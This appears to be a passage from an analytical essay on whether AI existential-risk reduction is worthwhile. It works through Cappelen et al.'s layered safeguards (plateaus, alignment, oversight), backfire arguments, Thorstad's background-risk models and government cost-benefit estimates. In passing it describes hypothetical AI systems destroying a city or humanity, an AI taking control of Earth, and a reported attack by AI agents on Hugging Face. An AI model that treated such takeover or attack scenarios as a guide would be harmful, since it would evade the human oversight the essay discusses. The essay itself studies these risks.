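Yudkowsky warns against assuming the hopeful case is true on the grounds that nothing we do matters much otherwise. In his experience, people who assume one convenient thing go on to assume others. Each time they learn something discouraging, they say that if it were true they would be doomed anyway, so they may as well suppose it is false. After a few such assumptions, they are planning for a world that is very unlikely to be the real one.

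Suppose the chance of survival is 10%, and someone has a scheme that would raise it to 60% if three assumptions all hold. Each has a 20% chance of being true, independently of the others, so the chance that all three are true is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If any of them is false, the scheme takes money and people away from more useful work and lowers the chance of survival by one percentage point. Its expected effect in percentage points is:

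0.008 × 50 − 0.992 × 1 = −0.6

A person who considers only the convenient world sees a gain of 50 points, but the scheme makes things slightly worse. The pessimist in the earlier example avoids this mistake because she gives the hopeful case only 10% of the weight and counts what her work would do in the other 90%.

This doesn't rule out working on something that will help only if other things also go right. *Don't die with dignity* suggests that any plan that succeeds will probably need several things to go right, so it makes sense to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. The researcher has to account for how unlikely they are when she compares this work with her other options.

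### Is one safeguard enough?

So far we have assumed that each project multiplies the odds of survival by a fixed amount. Whether that is realistic depends on what has to happen for humanity to survive. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways it could happen:

- Technical plateau: the science turns out to be too hard, so nobody builds extremely powerful AI.
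- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research.
- Alignment: people build extremely powerful AI, but its goals give it no reason to destroy us.
- Oversight: some AI systems would destroy us, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

They treat these as four layers of protection and assume that humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the risk is the four probabilities of failure multiplied together. Each one has to be the probability that a layer fails given that the layers before it have failed, because the failures may be connected. For example, an AI system whose goals conflict with ours will also be harder to oversee.

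If each layer has a 90% chance of failing, the risk is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is 1 in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues think the last figure is much too optimistic. They point out that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would need to be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get the risk down to 5%.

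Now suppose that safety work cuts one layer's probability of failure from 0.9 to 0.8. The layer matters only if the other three fail, which has a probability of 0.9³, so the risk falls by:

0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729

That is a reduction of 7.3 percentage points. If every layer had only a 50% chance of failing, cutting one to 40% would lower the risk by 1.25 points, because another layer would probably have prevented the disaster anyway. In this model, pessimists have more reason than optimists to improve a safeguard.

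The pattern reverses if humanity needs all four safeguards to work:

| Each safeguard's chance of failing | Risk if any one is enough | Fall in risk if one fails 10 points less often | Risk if all four must work | Fall in risk if one fails 10 points less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 7.3 points | 99.99% | 0.01 points |
| 50% | 6.25% | 1.25 points | 93.75% | 1.25 points |
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.01 points | 34% | 7.3 points |

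Two people who both think safeguards are weak could therefore disagree completely about whether strengthening one is worthwhile. If we need all of them to work, improving several at once also helps. Raising one of the four safeguards from a 50% chance of working to 60% adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of survival, but raising all four adds 6.7 points, more than four times as much.

The structure also affects how easy it is to believe that disaster is nearly certain. If any one of the four layers is enough, someone who puts the risk at 99.9% must be at least 99.9% sure that each layer will fail once the earlier ones have. That is a lot of confidence to have about something as unpredictable as whether governments will ban a technology. If humanity instead needs four separate things to go right, someone can reach the same 99.9% by giving each an 18% chance of going right.

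The real situation is probably a mix of the two. Even if any one of the four layers would save us, a layer can have several parts that all have to work. Oversight, for example, requires people to detect a dangerous system and switch it off. If each step independently has a 30% chance of working, oversight has a 9% chance. Improving detection to 40% raises that to 12%. How much this lowers the overall risk depends on how likely the other three layers are to fail.

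### When safety work backfires

Some critics think safety work can make a catastrophe more likely. This objection is inconsistent with the view that the outcome is fixed, because work that can raise the risk affects the outcome. And if the risk were already 99.9%, the work could add at most 0.1 percentage points. The objection is more serious for people who think humanity has a reasonable chance of avoiding catastrophe.

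Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030, an AI system tries to destroy a small city, and a safety technology stops it. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research. In 2040, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have stopped the research in time.

Suppose the city has 100,000 people, and a ban would lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, saving 800 million lives in expectation. Saving the city then does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of a ban by more than 1 in 8,000. With these figures, the argument is hard to dismiss as far-fetched.

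But a threshold that low also works against the argument, because a disaster could lead governments to rush to build AI weapons in secret. Even a 1 in 8,000 chance of a reaction that raises the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would cancel out an equal chance of a ban. Nobody can estimate the effects of a disaster on world politics that precisely. Cappelen and colleagues themselves note that cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. They accept that preventing a particular accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, and they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

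They do recommend trying to turn accidents, or near-accidents, into support for a ban, which they call accident leveraging. They add that people who favor this may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay after an accident over laws that require a licence in advance, because licences would prevent more accidents. Accepting more accidents to win support for a ban seems wrong when a near-accident might be enough. The people who stop the attack on the city can publish exactly what the system tried to do. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but Amodei still gave the attack as one of his reasons for slowing down.

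Governments may also restrict AI before a disaster happens. In June 2026, the United States ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which closed shortly before that order, experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

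Safety research can also speed up the development of more capable AI. Developers often improve a model's behavior by asking people which of two answers they prefer and training the model to give more answers like those. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this training will prevent a catastrophe in the long run but say it may make models easier to use. Models that are easier to use attract more customers, whose money pays for more powerful models.

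The previous section assumed that each year of preparation lowers the risk by two percentage points. Suppose a safety technique directly lowers the risk by three points but also brings dangerous AI forward. If dangerous AI arrives six months sooner, we lose one point of risk reduction from preparation, so the technique lowers the risk by two points overall. If it arrives two years sooner, we lose four points, and the overall risk rises by one. The technique is worth having as long as it brings dangerous AI forward by less than 18 months.

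Only the time lost because of the research itself should count. If a company trying to please its customers would have discovered the same technique six months later, the safety researchers have brought the technique's commercial effects forward by six months at most. They can also choose projects with fewer commercial uses. For example, a better way to catch a model planning to escape will probably sell fewer subscriptions than a better way to make models follow instructions.

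Safety work is harder to separate from capabilities work when AI systems do the research. Agents like the ones that reduced bad behavior in other models could use the same skills to make models more capable. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Some also explained why certain remedies might be worse than the problem.

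Finally, companies may respond to better safeguards by taking more risks, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster. Cappelen and colleagues think this has already happened many times, because developers keep giving up some control over safe systems in exchange for more power. If safety work removes four points of risk and companies respond by adding three, the world is still one point safer and has more useful AI. If companies add five, the researchers would have done more good by getting them to agree on limits before handing over the safeguards.

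## If the danger keeps returning, is lowering it once worthwhile?

Even if safety work gets humanity through this century, the same dangers may return in the next one. A house with a 1% risk of flooding each year will almost certainly flood within five centuries, and someone could argue that humanity is in the same position. If a catastrophe is bound to happen eventually, lowering the risk now only postpones it.

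If the risk is r in every century, the probability of surviving T centuries is (1 − r)ᵀ:

| Centuries | Survival if r = 20% | Survival if r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 99% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | 90% |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁹⁷ | 37% |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 1 in 22,000 |

Catastrophe is certain in the long run in both columns, but it takes much longer in the second. If the risk per century is r, the expected number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r, which is 4 at 20% and 999 at 0.1%. The heart patient will also die eventually, but he still has good reason to want another thirty years.

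Catastrophe isn't certain if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk were 20% in the first century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about a 65% chance of surviving forever. But the risk could also rise. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), it rises as AI makes the world richer. Extinction is then certain, and quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's expected lifespan.

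### Why a higher risk doesn't make the work more valuable

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad asks how much it is worth to lower the risk once. He starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk, r. Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk but doesn't change the risk in later centuries.

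- The risk this century falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving it rises by f·r.
- Surviving it is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries that follow, which comes to v/r.
- The gain is therefore f·r × v/r = f·v.

The gain doesn't depend on r. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, however high the risk is:

| Risk per century | Rise in the chance of surviving this century | Expected value of surviving it | Gain |
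|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 5 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
| 2% | 1 point | 50 centuries | 0.5 centuries |
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 1,000 centuries | 0.5 centuries |

This is surprising because we usually have more reason to deal with a probable threat than an improbable one. Halving a 20% risk does raise humanity's chance of surviving this century more than halving a smaller one would. But the survivors face another 20% risk in every later century, so they can't expect to last long. In this model the two effects cancel exactly.

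The higher the risk, the less we gain by lowering it by a given number of percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 points is worth six months of human existence when the risk is 20%, but fifty years when it is 0.2%.

Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one extra century. Bostrom valued a tiny reduction in risk at 100 million lives by counting everyone who could live in the next billion years. If humanity faced a 20% risk every century, the same reduction would be worth about 50 lives. Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) lists ignoring this background risk as one of the three.

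Future centuries may be better than this one, with more people living longer lives. If a century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half a century at today's value when the risk is 20%, and fifty centuries when it is 0.2%. Thorstad finds that faster growth makes the work more valuable but widens the gap between pessimists' and optimists' estimates of its value.

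### The time of perils

The main reply is that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies that can destroy them, and that those that learn to control the technologies become much safer.

Let the risk be r this century and s in every later century. Surviving this century is then worth v/s, so the gain becomes:

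f·r × v/s = f·r·v/s

If r is 20% and s is 0.1%, this is 200 times f·v. Halving this century's risk is then worth 100 centuries instead of half a century. A higher risk now also makes reducing it more valuable, as people first expected.

The gain shrinks if the perilous period lasts longer, because humanity is less likely to reach safety. For a period of N centuries, Thorstad derives:

f·v[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f·r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

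The first part is the gain during the perilous period and the second is the gain from being more likely to reach safety. With a 20% risk during the period, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth this many centuries:

| Length of the perilous period | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
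| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

He compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance on each day of a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving, so it makes sense to try hard to stay alive. The second will almost certainly die within the year, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

The fall in risk also has to last. If the risk dropped to 0.1% for ten centuries and then returned permanently to 20%, lowering it this century would be worth about 3 times f·v instead of 200 times f·v.

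### Will the risk fall?

Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, but the risk from natural causes at only one in 10,000. Humanity would therefore be very safe if it could control the dangers it creates. He hopes humanity will become wiser and acquire virtues such as patience and unity, as a child does when growing up.

Thorstad replies that Ord doesn't explain how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. Unity would help, because a country with 5% of the world's population might ignore the other 95% when it decides how much to spend on preventing extinction. A united world would count everyone, but this would make prevention at most twenty times as important. More patient governments would also help, but voters might reject a government much more patient than they are.

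The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that growth will eventually make people safer. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but objects that the argument treats consumption as the source of danger, when pessimists worry mostly about new technology. Technology meant for safety can also be dangerous, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it. Each country would also prefer to let others pay for safety.

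Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but those risks are a tiny part of Ord's estimate. A small colony on Mars probably wouldn't stop an AI system that had taken control of Earth.

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI could end the time of perils. Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk, made this argument in a 2022 comment. He thinks AI that shares our goals could block AI that doesn't, and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Cheap detection and sterilisation could also protect people from engineered diseases. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates about AI risk, records five speakers claiming that advanced AI could deal with other threats to humanity's existence.

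This would explain a fall in risk large enough to matter. But an AI system that could enforce a treaty for billions of years could also keep a tyrant in power for that long, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. People would also have to build such a system safely, and the danger that they won't is a large part of today's risk.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, adds that some dangers don't return. The risk of nuclear war accumulates as long as countries have nuclear weapons. But the creation of superintelligent AI may be a single dangerous transition, and if humanity survives it, much of the risk may be over. Counting the same risk again every century would then be a mistake. Thorstad could answer that later inventions may bring dangerous transitions of their own, since future technology will probably be far more powerful than ours.

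### Not knowing how high the risk will be

Nobody knows what the risk will be in a thousand years, and averaging over the possibilities makes long-term survival more likely than it might seem. The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the annual risk is at least ten times lower. If we find 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, nearly all of which comes from the lower rate.

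The same applies to the time of perils. Suppose someone has a credence of 5% that the risk will fall from 20% to 0.1% after this century, and 95% that it will stay at 20%. The expected gain from removing a fraction f of this century's risk is:

0.95 × f·v + 0.05 × 200 × f·v ≈ 11 × f·v

Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a lasting safe state if it survives. If that chance is 50%, the gain is about 100 times f·v, but if it is 0.5%, the gain is only about twice f·v.

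So Thorstad's simple result holds only for someone who is almost certain that the risk will stay high. This credence matters a great deal, but any particular figure is hard to justify. *Extinction risk and longtermism* proposes a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why it shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement.

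### Lowering the risk once or for good

The owner of the house by the river can put up a temporary barrier, which halves the risk of flooding for one year, or raise the house, which halves the risk every year. Over thirty years, the barrier lowers the probability of a flood from 26.0% to 25.7%, while raising the house lowers it to 14%.

For humanity, Thorstad calculates that removing a fraction f of the risk in every century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. In centuries of human existence:

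| Share of the risk removed | This century only | Every century, if r = 20% | Every century, if r = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 45 | 9,000 |

If the risk is 20% per century, halving it permanently is worth ten times as much as halving it for one century. A project with only a one in five chance of halving it permanently could therefore be the better choice. If the risk is 0.1% per century, permanence matters much more, because humanity will probably survive long enough to benefit.

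It is hard to know whether anything people do today will last that long. An institution that prevents catastrophes might survive for several centuries, but Thorstad doubts that it would survive for millions of years. In his simple model, even removing all risk for N centuries adds only N centuries of value.

A temporary measure can be enough against a danger that comes only once. If creating superintelligent AI is the dangerous step, a safeguard that works during that step doesn't have to keep working for a million years.

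### The people who are already alive

Lowering the risk once can still be worthwhile if Thorstad's result is right, because a century of human existence is worth a great deal and includes the lives of everyone alive now. Thorstad disputes the claim that this work has astronomical value, but he allows that some of it may be worth doing for today's people alone.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that much risk reduction is worthwhile. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, they put the risk at 17% over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade if it stays constant. That gives the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a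 car accident.

They propose measures such as developing vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, taking nuclear missiles off high alert and funding AI safety research. They expect these to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation of the benefits is deliberately cautious:

- There are 330 million Americans, and each one's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
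- At $7 million per life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.
- About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The measures are therefore worth the money even if we ignore foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. If they also value a life at $11.8 million and discount at 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

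The argument is weakest on how much the measures would reduce the risk. If we count only living Americans and keep the other cautious assumptions, the measures have to lower the risk by about 0.08 percentage points to be worth $400 billion. If the risk is 1.85%, that means removing about 4% of it, which seems achievable. But if the risk is a tenth as high, the measures would have to remove more than 40% of it. Shulman and Thornley don't fully defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points for the reduction, and they admit that the estimates for AI are the most speculative.

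In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. In most of the scenarios he considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

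A government that thought only of its living citizens would still neglect some useful precautions. For example, a refuge where a few thousand people could survive a catastrophe and rebuild would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should spend as much on refuges as citizens are willing to pay out of concern for future people. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year.

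For most precautions, though, whether the danger returns doesn't affect this argument. If the risk is still 1.85% in the following decade, the people alive then will have the same reason to lower it, just as a homeowner has reason to renew her insurance after a year without a fire.
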